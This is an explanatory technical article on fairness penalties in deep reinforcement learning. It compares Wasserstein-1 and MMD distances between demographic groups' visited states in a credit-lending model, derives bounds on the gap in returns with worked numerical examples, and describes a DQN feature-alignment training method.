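# Wasserstein and MMD penalties for equalising the states that demographic groups visit in deep reinforcement learning

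## Groups, visited states and two ways to measure the distance between them

Long-term fairness is the part of algorithmic fairness that deals with decisions whose effects accumulate. The usual example is a lender whose approvals change the credit scores it will use for later decisions. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score, and defaulting lowers it. After enough rounds of lending, the lender's own policy has partly shaped the population it faces. Familiar fairness rules, such as equal approval rates for two demographic groups, constrain the decisions in each round but not where the groups end up.

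Some researchers have tried to build that condition into training in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over many steps. They add a penalty that grows as the groups' distributions of visited states (here, credit scores) move apart. They have measured the distance between these distributions with the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

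### Equal approval rates, unequal scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) first showed, in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, that a one-round fairness rule can hurt the group it is meant to protect. In their model, each person has a score and a probability ρ of repaying that depends on it. Repayment raises the score, and default lowers it by more. In their simulations the changes are +75 and −150 points, so an approved borrower's expected change is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. They assume that refused applicants' scores stay the same on average.

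Suppose the lender approves half of each group. In one group, the approved borrowers repay 90% of the time and gain 52.5 points on average. In the other, they repay 60% of the time and lose 15 points on average. Across all members, approved or not, the first group's mean rises by about 26 points and the second's falls by 7.5. The gap between the groups grows by almost 34 points even though their approval rates are identical.

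A lender that cares only about profit would not have made many of those loans. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8, well above the borrower's break-even point of two-thirds. Liu and colleagues prove that when the lender's break-even point is higher than the borrower's, unconstrained profit-seeking never lowers a group's mean score. This guarantee no longer holds if the lender must approve every group at the same rate. The most profitable common rate depends on the groups' sizes. If the disadvantaged group is small, that rate is close to the one that suits the majority, and the lender has to approve applicants with much lower scores in the smaller group to meet it.

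The effect appeared when they ran the model on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. At the four-to-one ratio, equal approval rates lowered the expected mean score of black borrowers. At ten to one they did not, because the lender was so cautious to begin with. Equalising approval rates only among people who would repay lowered neither group's expected mean at either ratio, although Liu and colleagues show that it can do so under other conditions. They also describe conditions under which both rules help. The score distributions and repayment rates are data, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions and the simulation covers one round. The result therefore shows that harm is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

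Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, list this finding among the central results on long-term fairness: imposing fairness in each round may not produce fairness over the whole period. They ask when a lender that gives fairness more weight than the historical data seem to justify ends up better off, once each policy is evaluated on the population it has produced. On credit-score data, with a lender that bears no cost for people it refuses, fairer policies did at least as well as policies with small fairness weights on both the lender's results and fairness, and strictly better on one of the two. They also warn that if the lender's loss counts prediction errors, it can fall because applicants have become *less* qualified. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence about what has happened to the groups.

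*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), by the same three researchers, surveys the available methods. Most use reinforcement learning. Some definitions of long-term fairness add up the disparity over all steps, while others discount it. Nearly all the methods assume that the lender can observe who is able to repay. In practice a lender learns this only about the people it approves, and the paper proves that zero disparity among approved applicants does not imply zero disparity in the population. Comparing visited states avoids part of this problem because a lender also has the observable features of refused applicants, but the problem still affects any fairness measure based on repayment.

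### One decision process for each group

The standard model for decisions over many rounds is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022) give each of two demographic groups its own MDP. The two MDPs share their states, actions and discount factor but may differ in everything else. For the lender, this means that both groups have the same score scale and the same possible decisions, but they may start from different scores, and the same loan may change their scores differently.

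A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return of group g under a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it produces, and its expected value is

$$\eta_g^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Return disparity is the absolute difference between the two groups' expected returns. Return parity holds if that difference is at most a chosen tolerance ε. The designer decides what the reward represents. It could be the lender's profit or the borrower's benefit, and return parity means something different in each case.

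The penalties act on a different object, the state visitation distribution. This is the discounted share of time that a group spends in each state:

$$\mu_g^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s).$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. Multiplying $\mu_g^\pi$ by the policy gives the occupancy measure, the same discounted share counted over state-action pairs: $\rho_g^\pi(s,a) = \mu_g^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call it the policy's statistical "footprint", a record of which states the policy visits and which actions it takes there. The expected return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. Because of this identity, the distance between two groups' state distributions can bound the gap between their returns, given some conditions on the rewards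 and the policies.

In a small example, there are two states, low and high, and both groups start in low. At every later step, group 0 is in high with probability 0.8 and group 1 with probability 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, so the starting step has weight 0.1 and all later steps together have weight 0.9. The visitation share of high is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for group 0 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for group 1, which leaves 0.28 and 0.55 for low. If the lender approves everybody in high and half of those in low, group 0's occupancy measure puts 0.72 on approval in high, 0.14 on approval in low and 0.14 on refusal in low. If each step in high earns a reward of 1 and each step in low earns 0, the returns are 7.2 and 4.5, a disparity of 2.7.

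The shares are below 0.8 and 0.5 because discounting gives the early steps more weight. With γ = 0.9, the first seven steps carry just over half of the total weight. A discount factor of 0.99 would move the shares to about 0.79 and 0.50. How well a penalty on visitation distributions captures long-term behaviour therefore depends on the discount factor, and two groups can have the same visitation distribution but settle into different long-run distributions over states.

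### Distances built from test functions

With two states, comparing 0.72 with 0.45 is enough. With hundreds of score levels, or a vector of income, debt and payment history, somebody has to decide how to turn many differences into one number. A natural way is to choose a function f of the state, average it over each group's distribution and subtract. An integral probability metric, or IPM, is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ can show:

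$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(P,Q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big|\mathbb{E}_{P}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]\big|.$$

The function that attains the maximum, if one exists, is called the witness function. The distance depends on which class of functions is allowed. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) points out that with no restriction, the distance is zero for identical distributions and infinite for all others, because any function that shows a difference can be multiplied by an arbitrarily large number. Limiting the functions' absolute values gives the total variation distance, limiting their slope gives W1, and limiting a norm defined by a kernel gives MMD.

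W1 is easiest to grasp in a form that does not mention functions at all. Picture one distribution as a pile of sand and the other as the shape it has to take. A transport plan, or coupling, Γ specifies how much sand goes from each point x to each point y, and W1 is the average distance travelled under the cheapest plan:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{\Gamma\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\Gamma}\big[d(x,y)\big].$$

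Here Π(P, Q) is the set of plans that start from P and end at Q, and the designer supplies d, a distance between states. In the example, turning group 0's distribution into group 1's leaves 0.45 of the mass in high and 0.28 in low, and moves the remaining 0.27 from high to low. If the two states are a distance of 1 apart, W1 is 0.27.

For a single numerical feature, W1 can be computed as the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves, and it has the same unit as the feature. If one group's credit scores had the same distribution as the other's, but shifted down by 40 points, W1 would be 40 points.

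The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem connects this picture to the IPM definition. The cheapest transport cost equals

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]\Big),$$

where the maximum runs over 1-Lipschitz functions, those whose value changes by at most one unit for each unit of distance. In the two-state example the best such function is 1 in high and 0 in low, and the difference in averages is again 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.27. This dual form is the one that deep learning uses. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, trained a neural network, the critic, to approximate the witness function from samples, which turns a search over transport plans into ordinary network training. If the critic's slope can reach some K other than 1, the best value it can attain is K times W1. A penalty computed this way may therefore track the distance only up to a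 constant factor.

MMD replaces the slope limit with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two states are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp\!\big(-d(x,y)^2/(2h^2)\big)$. It equals 1 for identical states and fades as they separate, and the bandwidth h sets how fast. The kernel also defines a space of functions with its own norm, and MMD is the IPM over functions in that space whose norm is at most one. Unlike W1, it has a closed formula:

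$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)],$$

with X and X′ drawn independently from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. In words: the average similarity within each group, minus twice the average similarity between the groups.

The formula rests on a property of the kernel's function space. Evaluating a function f at a point x is the same as taking its inner product with k(·, x). So the difference between the two averages of f equals the inner product of f with one fixed function,

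$$w(x) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,X)]-\mathbb{E}[k(x,Y)].$$

Among functions f of norm at most one, the inner product is largest when f points in the same direction as w, so the witness function is w up to scale. The maximum is the norm of w, and its square gives the three averages above. The witness function is positive at states that resemble those of the first distribution more than those of the second, and it can be found without training a network.

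In the two-state example with h = 1, the similarity between low and high is $e^{-1/2}$, about 0.607. The formula reduces to MMD² = 2 × 0.27² × (1 − 0.607), or about 0.057, so MMD is about 0.24. The witness function w is about +0.106 in high and −0.106 in low. The factor 2 inside the exponent, which *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) also uses, is a convention. Without it, the same example would give an MMD of 0.30, so an MMD value means little unless the author states the kernel.

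*Localizing Global Discrepancies* notes that when a small fraction of a population changes, the witness function changes in proportion to that fraction, and the squared MMD in proportion to its square. In the two-state case, halving the difference between 0.72 and 0.45 halves both W1 and MMD but cuts the squared MMD to a quarter. A training penalty on the squared MMD therefore weakens quickly as the groups converge.

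### What counts as close

W1 depends on a distance d between states, which the designer chooses. In their survey of optimal transport in reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues call this ground cost "a modelling choice, not a numerical detail". In the lending case, if d is the difference in score points, a borrower's move from 600 to 610 covers the same distance as a move from 750 to 760, even if only the first crosses an approval threshold. If the state also includes income in dollars and d is plain Euclidean distance, the penalty will mostly measure differences in income. Rescaling a variable therefore changes which differences between groups the training reduces.

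MMD also depends on this choice, and on the bandwidth h. States much closer together than h count as nearly the same. States several bandwidths apart count as almost entirely dissimilar, and moving them even further apart makes little difference. In the table, the visitation shares stay at 0.72 and 0.45, and only the distance between low and high changes.

| Distance between low and high | W1 | MMD, h = 1 | MMD, h = 10 |
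|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

W1 grows in proportion to the distance between the states. With a bandwidth of 10, MMD also grows nearly in proportion over short distances, but is about a tenth as large as W1. With a bandwidth of 1, MMD has almost stopped growing by the time the states are 10 apart.

Other ways of comparing distributions do not use the distance between states. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two probabilities state by state, through their ratio. For the two groups it is about 0.15 (taking group 0's distribution first), whether low and high are one unit apart or ten. That may be acceptable when both groups visit every state, but the KL divergence fails when they share few states. Suppose every member of one group is at 0 and every member of the other is at 10. In this case, which *The Little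 Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) works through, W1 is 10, the distance that all the mass has to travel. If training moves the second group to 9, W1 drops to 9, but the KL divergence is infinite before and after. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related but bounded measure that compares each distribution with their average, stays at its maximum of log 2.

Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point with two parallel vertical segments a distance θ apart, each carrying a uniform distribution. W1 equals θ, but for every nonzero θ the KL divergence is infinite, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 and the total variation distance is 1. A flat or infinite quantity cannot guide gradient-based training because it does not show whether a small change in the policy has helped. The survey by Zhu and colleagues describes this problem in imitation learning, where an untrained learner visits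 states that the expert never reached and the comparison saturates just when guidance would be most useful.

When states are continuous, two finite batches of sampled borrowers almost never share a point, so a point-by-point comparison finds no overlap even between very similar groups. W1 and MMD avoid this problem because W1 uses the distances between sampled states and MMD uses their similarity.

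MMD copes with weak overlap only if its kernel is suitable. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 and point masses at 0 and 10, MMD is almost at its maximum of √2, and moving the mass at 10 to 9 changes it too little to train on. A bandwidth of 10 restores the signal. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) recommends the rational quadratic kernel for its much better tail behaviour. Its similarity falls more slowly with distance, so distant states still affect MMD.

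A small MMD does not guarantee a small W1. If two groups are identical and 1% of one is moved 100 units away, W1 rises to 1, while MMD with a Gaussian kernel cannot exceed about 0.014 whatever the bandwidth. To link the two distances formally, Mohammadi, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation*, restricted the class of distributions and used Matérn kernels instead of the Gaussian kernel, which does not meet the condition their comparison relies on. The difference matters for fairness because the 1% could be the borrowers whom the lender's policy has pushed deepest into debt, and their debt would barely raise a Gaussian MMD penalty.

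Both distances are also symmetric between the groups. In the two-state example, training could reduce either distance to zero by raising group 1's chance of being in the high state from 0.5 to 0.8, or by lowering group 0's from 0.8 to 0.5. The penalty is the same for both solutions, so only the reward term in the objective can favour one over the other. If that reward is the lender's profit, the favoured solution may not be the one the borrowers would choose.

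## Why matching visited states limits the gap in returns

Chi and colleagues aim for equal returns, so that two groups do equally well over time, and prove that the distance between the groups' visited states limits how far their returns can differ. This theorem is the main theoretical reason to expect that penalising differences in visited states will help. However, it relies on conditions that a realistic lending policy can violate, and the paper's simplified bound omits a factor that is often 10 or 100.

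### When no policy can equalise the returns

Return parity allows each group its own policy. Chi and colleagues look for the pair of policies that solves

$$\max_{\pi_0,\pi_1}\ \lambda\,\eta_0^{\pi_0}+(1-\lambda)\,\eta_1^{\pi_1}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta_{\text{Ret}}=\big|\eta_0^{\pi_0}-\eta_1^{\pi_1}\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

where λ is group 0's share of the population. A small group has little weight in this objective, so it depends on the constraint for protection. If the reward is a user's satisfaction with a recommended film, parity means that both groups enjoy their recommendations about equally in the long run. In their predictive policing example, the reward is the ratio of crimes that officers discover to crimes that the system predicted. Parity there concerns how accurate the system is in each community, and tells us little about how the residents fare.

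Chi and colleagues prove that equal returns are sometimes impossible, using an example with two states that nobody leaves, whatever action the policy takes. One state gives a reward of c(1 − γ) at every step and the other gives none. Group 0 starts in the first state and group 1 in the second, so their returns are c and 0 under every policy. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, the gap is 10.

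No policy can bring the groups' visited states closer together in this example either. If the measured distance between the groups shrank during training, it would have to be a distance between something other than their states, such as learned representations of those states.

In small problems, a designer can check whether parity is achievable by solving a linear programme. This works because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, as are the equations that link it to the starting states and transition probabilities. Chi and colleagues write a version of the programme in terms of state values and derive a sufficient condition for parity. Their version is flawed because its constraints stop the values from falling below the optimal ones but let them rise above. In the example with two inescapable states, group 1's value can be set to c, which satisfies the parity constraint even though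 group 1 earns 0 under every policy. A programme written in occupancy measures has no solution in this example when ε is below c, which is the correct result.

Both versions need at least one variable for every state, so they become impractical when the state is a long vector of features. For such problems, Chi and colleagues use a bound whose main term a learner can estimate from samples.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

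The derivation starts from the fact that a return is an average reward divided by 1 − γ. Writing $\rho_g$ for group g's occupancy measure under its own policy,

$$(1-\gamma)(\eta_0-\eta_1)=\sum_{s,a} r_0\,\rho_0-\sum_{s,a} r_1\,\rho_1.$$

The two sums differ both in their rewards and in their occupancy measures. To separate these differences, subtract and add $\sum r_1\rho_0$, which is what group 0 would earn with group 1's rewards:

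$$\sum_{s,a} (r_0-r_1)\,\rho_0+\sum_{s,a} r_1\,(\rho_0-\rho_1).$$

The first sum is an average of the reward difference, so its size is at most the largest difference at any state and action, $\|r_0-r_1\|_\infty$.

The second sum still mixes two effects, because each occupancy measure is a state distribution times a policy, $\rho_g=\mu_g\pi_g$. Now subtract and add the term $\sum r_1\mu_0\pi_1$, which combines group 0's states with group 1's policy. The second sum becomes

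$$\sum_s \mu_0(s)\sum_a r_1(s,a)\big[\pi_0(a\mid s)-\pi_1(a\mid s)\big]+\sum_s\big[\mu_0(s)-\mu_1(s)\big]\,\bar r_1(s),$$

where $\bar r_1(s)=\sum_a\pi_1(a\mid s)\,r_1(s,a)$ is the reward that group 1's policy collects on average in state s.

If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the first part is at most R times the average difference between the policies over the states that group 0 visits. The second part is the difference between the averages of $\bar r_1$ under $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The IPM $d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu_0,\mu_1)$ is the largest such difference over a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, so the second part is at most $d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu_0,\mu_1)$ if $\bar r_1$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$.

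Swapping the groups at the start gives the same bound, except that the policy difference is now an average over group 1's states. Both versions hold, so the smaller one does. The result is Theorem 3.1:

$$\Delta_{\text{Ret}}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|r_0-r_1\|_\infty+R\,\min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_g}\|\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_1(\cdot\mid s)\|_1+d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu_0,\mu_1)\Big).$$

The reward term is part of the problem, so training cannot change it. The policy term can be much larger than its real effect on the gap. In the earlier two-state example, the groups spend 0.72 and 0.45 of their discounted time in high, which gives a reward of 1 per step. Suppose the lender approves half of group 0's applicants in low but none of group 1's, and the visitation shares stay the same. The policies agree in high and differ by |0.5 − 0| + |0.5 − 1| = 1 in low. Group 0 spends less time in low, 0.28,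 so the policy term is 0.28, and the W1 term is 0.27. The bound is 5.5, but the gap is still 2.7 because the reward depends only on the state.

If both groups share one policy, the policy term disappears. Chi and colleagues therefore propose learning a shared policy and assume from then on that the groups' rewards are approximately equal.

### The factor missing from the simplified bound

With equal rewards and a shared policy, only the distance between the visitation distributions is left:

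$$\Delta_{\text{Ret}}\le\frac{d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu_0,\mu_1)}{1-\gamma}.$$

In their remark on the theorem, Chi and colleagues give this bound without dividing by 1 − γ, as $\Delta_{\text{Ret}}\le d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu_0,\mu_1)$. The two-state example contradicts that version, since the returns are 7.2 and 4.5, a gap of 2.7, while W1 is 0.27. With the division, the bound is 0.27/(1 − 0.9) = 2.7, which equals the gap because the reward, 1 in the high state and 0 in the low state, is a witness function of W1.

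Fan and Ramadge (2020) derive the same factor in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, which studies how far a policy's return in a learned model can stray from its return in the real environment. They prove that the returns of any two occupancy measures differ by at most $L_r W_1/(1-\gamma)$, where $L_r$ is the reward's Lipschitz constant, the most the reward can change per unit of distance.

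Chi and colleagues define the return as a plain discounted sum, but the simplified bound would be correct if returns were averages per step, 0.72 and 0.45 in the example. The mistake does not affect training, since a constant factor does not change which policy brings the groups closest together. It does matter when a measured distance is used to guarantee a limit on the gap in returns. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.5 in the example, W1 must be at most 0.05 when γ is 0.9, and at most 0.005 when γ is 0.99. An error of 0.01 in estimating W1 would be tolerable when γ is 0.9 but not when it is 0.99.

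The theorem also requires the reward to belong to the function class, which for W1 means a slope of at most 1. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) gives a general rule that covers steeper rewards, which is that a function's averages under two distributions differ by at most its Lipschitz constant times the W1 distance between them. If low and high are 100 score points apart, W1 is 27 points and the reward rises by 0.01 per point, so the bound is again 0.27. Changing the score's units therefore changes the penalty but not the bound on returns.

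For MMD, the reward's norm in the kernel's function space takes the place of the Lipschitz constant:

$$\Delta_{\text{Ret}}\le\frac{\|\bar r\|_{\mathcal{H}}\;\mathrm{MMD}(\mu_0,\mu_1)}{1-\gamma}.$$

On a finite set of states, the squared norm of the reward is $\bar r^{\top}K^{-1}\bar r$, where K is the matrix of similarities between states. In the example, the similarity is 0.607, so the norm is $1/\sqrt{1-0.607^2}$, about 1.26. Multiplying this by the MMD of 0.24 and dividing by 0.1 gives a bound of about 3.0, slightly above the true gap of 2.7.

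The slack comes from a constant part of the reward, which contributes equally to both groups' returns. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward in both states leaves the gap unchanged but reduces the reward's kernel norm to about 1.13. The bound then becomes exactly 2.7, because the shifted reward is proportional to the MMD witness function. The W1 bound needs no such adjustment, because adding a constant to the reward does not change its slope.

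The bandwidth affects the MMD much more than it affects the bound. In the table, the groups, the unshifted reward and the true gap of 2.7 stay the same.

| Bandwidth | MMD | Kernel norm of the reward | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.01 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.26 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 10.0 | 2.7 |

MMD falls by a factor of 13 from the first row to the last, while the reward's norm rises by a factor of 10. We can therefore use a small MMD to limit the gap in returns only if we know the reward's norm under the same kernel. That norm is rarely available when the policy is a neural network and the state has many features.

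### Comparing states and actions together

Chi and colleagues also prove a shorter bound, Theorem C.1. It stops the derivation after the first split and applies the IPM to the occupancy measures:

$$\Delta_{\text{Ret}}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|r_0-r_1\|_\infty+d_{\mathcal{F}}(\rho_0,\rho_1)\Big).$$

There is no separate policy term because the occupancy measure already includes the actions. The function class now contains functions of state and action, and it must include the raw reward r(s, a). The remark after this theorem leaves out the same factor.

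This version suits a designer who wants to train a separate policy for each group, but its distance also counts differences in actions that do not affect the reward. Suppose the lender in the two-state example approves everybody in high and half of those in low, in both groups. Turning group 0's occupancy measure into group 1's requires moving 0.27 of the mass out of "approval in high", half of it to "approval in low" and half to "refusal in low". If a change of action adds 1 to the distance, the moves contribute 0.135 × 1 and 0.135 × 2, for a total of 0.405. The bound is then 4.05, compared with 2.7 from the visited states alone.

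The designer could tighten the bound by shrinking the distance between actions. But if the reward depends on the action, its Lipschitz constant then grows, because the reward changes more per unit of distance. The designer still has to choose a distance between an approval and a refusal, in the same units as credit scores.

### Policies that switch abruptly

The condition in Theorem 3.1 applies to the policy-averaged reward $\bar r$. A smooth raw reward is not enough to satisfy it, because the policy can introduce jumps in $\bar r$.

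Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, give a simple example of the effect. The state is a number s, and the policy takes one action when s is below zero and another when s is zero or above. The first action has value s and the second has value s + 1. Both values change smoothly with s, but the value under the policy jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 0. Their example uses long-term values, and the same arithmetic applies to immediate rewards.

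If the two actions give rewards of s and s + 1 at each step, W1 can be almost zero while the returns are far apart. Suppose group 0 stays at +0.01 forever and receives the second action, while group 1 stays at −0.01 and receives the first. The groups earn 1.01 and −0.01 per step, so with γ at 0.9 their returns differ by 10.2. Their W1 is only 0.02, and each action's reward has a slope of 1, so a careless use of the bound would limit the gap to 0.2. In lending terms, the groups fall on either side of an approval threshold, and the penalty would be almost zero even though one group receives loans and the other does not.

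A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, must switch actions abruptly if it switches at all. Le Lan and colleagues prove that a continuous deterministic policy must take the same action everywhere when the state space is connected and the actions are discrete.

Whether $\bar r$ also jumps depends on the actions' immediate rewards at the switch. A lender that considers only the current round switches from refusing to approving where these rewards are equal, so $\bar r$ has a kink but no jump. A lender that looks ahead switches where the two actions have equal *long-term* value, and their immediate rewards will usually differ there. Chi and colleagues build on deep Q-learning, which chooses actions by estimated long-term value, so $\bar r$ is likely to jump in their setting. Taking a random action some of the time, as their method does during training,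 makes the jumps smaller but does not remove them.

The theorem still holds when there are finitely many states, the case Chi and colleagues mainly treat, because every function then has a finite Lipschitz constant. But the constant may be too large for the bound to be useful. If scores are one point apart and $\bar r$ jumps by 1 between neighbouring scores, the constant is at least 1 per point. For two groups whose W1 is 10 points, the bound is then at least 100, although the gap cannot exceed 10 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

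A policy that changes gradually does better. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, derive a Lipschitz constant for the value function, and its numerator is the constant for $\bar r$:

$$L_r^{s}+L_\pi L_r^{a}.$$

Here $L_r^s$ and $L_r^a$ measure how fast the reward changes with the state and with the action, and $L_\pi$ measures how fast the policy changes with the state. Suppose approval gives a reward of 1, refusal gives 0, and the probability of approval rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 50 score points. Then $L_\pi$ is 0.02 per point, and a W1 of 10 points limits the gap to 2. If the probability rises from 0 to 1 over 5 points instead, the limit is 20, which is again more than the largest possible gap.

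The theorem does not require a smooth value function, which would be a stronger assumption. Fan and Ramadge think value functions are unlikely to be smooth in general, because a slight push can make a robot at the edge of stability fall and lose many future rewards.

Switching to MMD does not help with jumps, because every function in a Gaussian kernel's space is infinitely differentiable. Even the short-sighted lender's reward, which has a kink, falls outside that space. Total variation does handle jumps. Fan and Ramadge prove, with no smoothness condition, that for rewards between 0 and $r^{\max}$ the gap is at most $r^{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between the occupancy measures. In the two-state example this again gives 2.7. But total variation provides no useful gradient when the groups share no states. This makes it a poor training penalty, unlike Wasserstein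 distance and MMD, which work well in training but do not fully cover abrupt policies.

How much this matters in practice depends on how many borrowers are near the threshold. One can replace $\bar r$ with a smoother function that differs from it only in a narrow band around the threshold, and apply the W1 bound to that function. For each group, this adds an error of at most the average difference between the two functions over that group's states. The error is small if few borrowers are in the band, but it may not be if the threshold runs through the middle of one group's scores.

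### Equal returns in different states

Chi and colleagues describe matching the visited states as a sufficient condition for a small return disparity, but it is not a necessary one. Suppose there are three states in a row, one unit apart, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Group 0 spends all its time in the middle state. Half of group 1 is always in the state with reward 0, and the other half is always in the state with reward 1. Both groups average a reward of 0.5 per step and have a return of 5, so return parity holds exactly, but the W1 distance between their state distributions is 1.

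An alignment penalty would reduce the distance between the groups' visited states, but it could make their returns less equal in the process. If the members of group 1 in the top state move down to the middle, W1 falls from 1 to 0.5. Group 1's return also falls, from 5 to 2.5, so the gap in returns grows from 0 to 2.5. The theorem limits how large the gap can be at a given distance, but does not guarantee that the gap shrinks whenever the distance does.

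Some differences between visited states don't affect the reward. Two groups of viewers may watch different films and enjoy them equally, but a penalty on the distance between their viewing histories would push the recommender to treat this difference in taste as a disparity. The same issue arises when researchers judge simulators. Dann and colleagues imagine an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts every policy's return perfectly, although its states are distributed differently from the real ones. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Dual-Frontier* that a learned model can be at the maximum total variation distance from the true one and still give the correct value for every policy.

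A designer who is confident in the reward might do better to constrain the values or returns directly, as *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. Matching states has the advantage that it does not depend on choosing the right reward. Because the IPM is the largest difference over a whole class of functions, a distance of zero means that every function in the class has the same average for both groups. Under a shared policy, that would include both the lender's profit and the borrower's benefit, as long as each belongs to the class and is the same function of the state for both groups. In the three-state example, return parity permits an arrangement in which half of group 1 stays at the bottom forever, and matching states would rule it out.

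If the groups earn different rewards in the same states, matching can create a gap in returns. Suppose group 0 earns 1 per step in high and group 1 earns only 0.8, perhaps because group 1 pays higher interest on the same loans. Group 0 spends 0.72 of its discounted time in high and group 1 spends 0.9, so both have a return of 7.2. If a penalty reduces group 1's share to 0.72, the two groups visit the states in the same proportions, but group 1's return falls to 5.76.

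## A deep Q-network that aligns the groups' features

Chi and colleagues turned their bound into a training method for recommender systems. Between ordinary training updates, the method takes extra steps that reduce an estimated distance, either W1 or MMD, between two groups of users. It measures this distance between features that a neural network computes from the users' states, not between the states themselves. The features can match while the groups' states stay as far apart as before, and the bound then gives no reason to expect a smaller gap in returns.

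### One iteration of training

The method builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. In a recommender system, the state summarises a user's history and each action is an item the system could recommend. The network estimates Q for every item at once, and the system recommends the item with the highest estimate.

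Chi and colleagues put a feature extractor in front of this network. The extractor is a small neural network that turns the raw state into a new vector of numbers, its features, and the Q-network reads only these features. Each group has its own extractor, $f_0$ or $f_1$, and its own replay buffer, which stores past experience. The groups share one Q-network. Their Algorithm 1 repeats three stages:

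1. The system makes recommendations to users in each group and stores the state, action, reward and next state in that group's buffer. With probability ε, it recommends a random item instead of the best one.
2. It draws batches from both buffers and trains the Q-network and both extractors together to predict returns more accurately.
3. It updates the extractors alone to reduce the estimated distance between the two groups' features. This is the alignment step.

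The second stage reduces the squared difference between $Q(f_g(s),a)$ and the target

$$y = r+\gamma\,Q'\Big(f_g(s'),\ \arg\max_{a'}Q\big(f_g(s'),a'\big)\Big).$$

Here Q′ is a second copy of the network. Double DQN, the variant that Chi and colleagues use, chooses the next action with Q and scores it with Q′, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. After each update, the copy's parameters θ′ move towards Q's parameters θ by the rule θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′. Chi and colleagues report τ = 0.99, which, taken literally, moves the copy 99% of the way at every update. Most implementations move it by about 1% or less, so the figure may follow the opposite convention, in which τ is the weight on θ′.

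This scheme has no penalty weight, so the designer controls the strength of the alignment through how often stage 3 runs compared with stage 2. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier method with the same components that instead adds the estimated distance, times a weight, to the prediction loss. That weight makes the trade-off explicit. With alternating steps, the trade-off also depends on the learning rates and on how far each step undoes the previous one.

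### The Wasserstein version

DQN-WASS estimates W1 with a critic, $c_\omega$, that reads features instead of states. Given $N_0$ feature vectors z from group 0 and $N_1$ from group 1, training adjusts the critic to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_W=\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i=1}^{N_0} c_\omega(z_0^i)-\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{j=1}^{N_1} c_\omega(z_1^j).$$

A gradient penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1, so that the maximum approximates W1:

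$$\mathcal{L}_{GP}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\|\nabla c_\omega(\hat z)\|_2-1\big)^2\Big].$$

The points $\hat z$ lie at random positions on straight lines between features of group 0 and features of group 1. The full objective is

$$\min_{f_0,f_1}\ \max_{\omega}\ \mathcal{L}_W-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{GP},\qquad \beta=10.$$

Updates to the critic raise the estimated distance, and updates to the extractors lower it.

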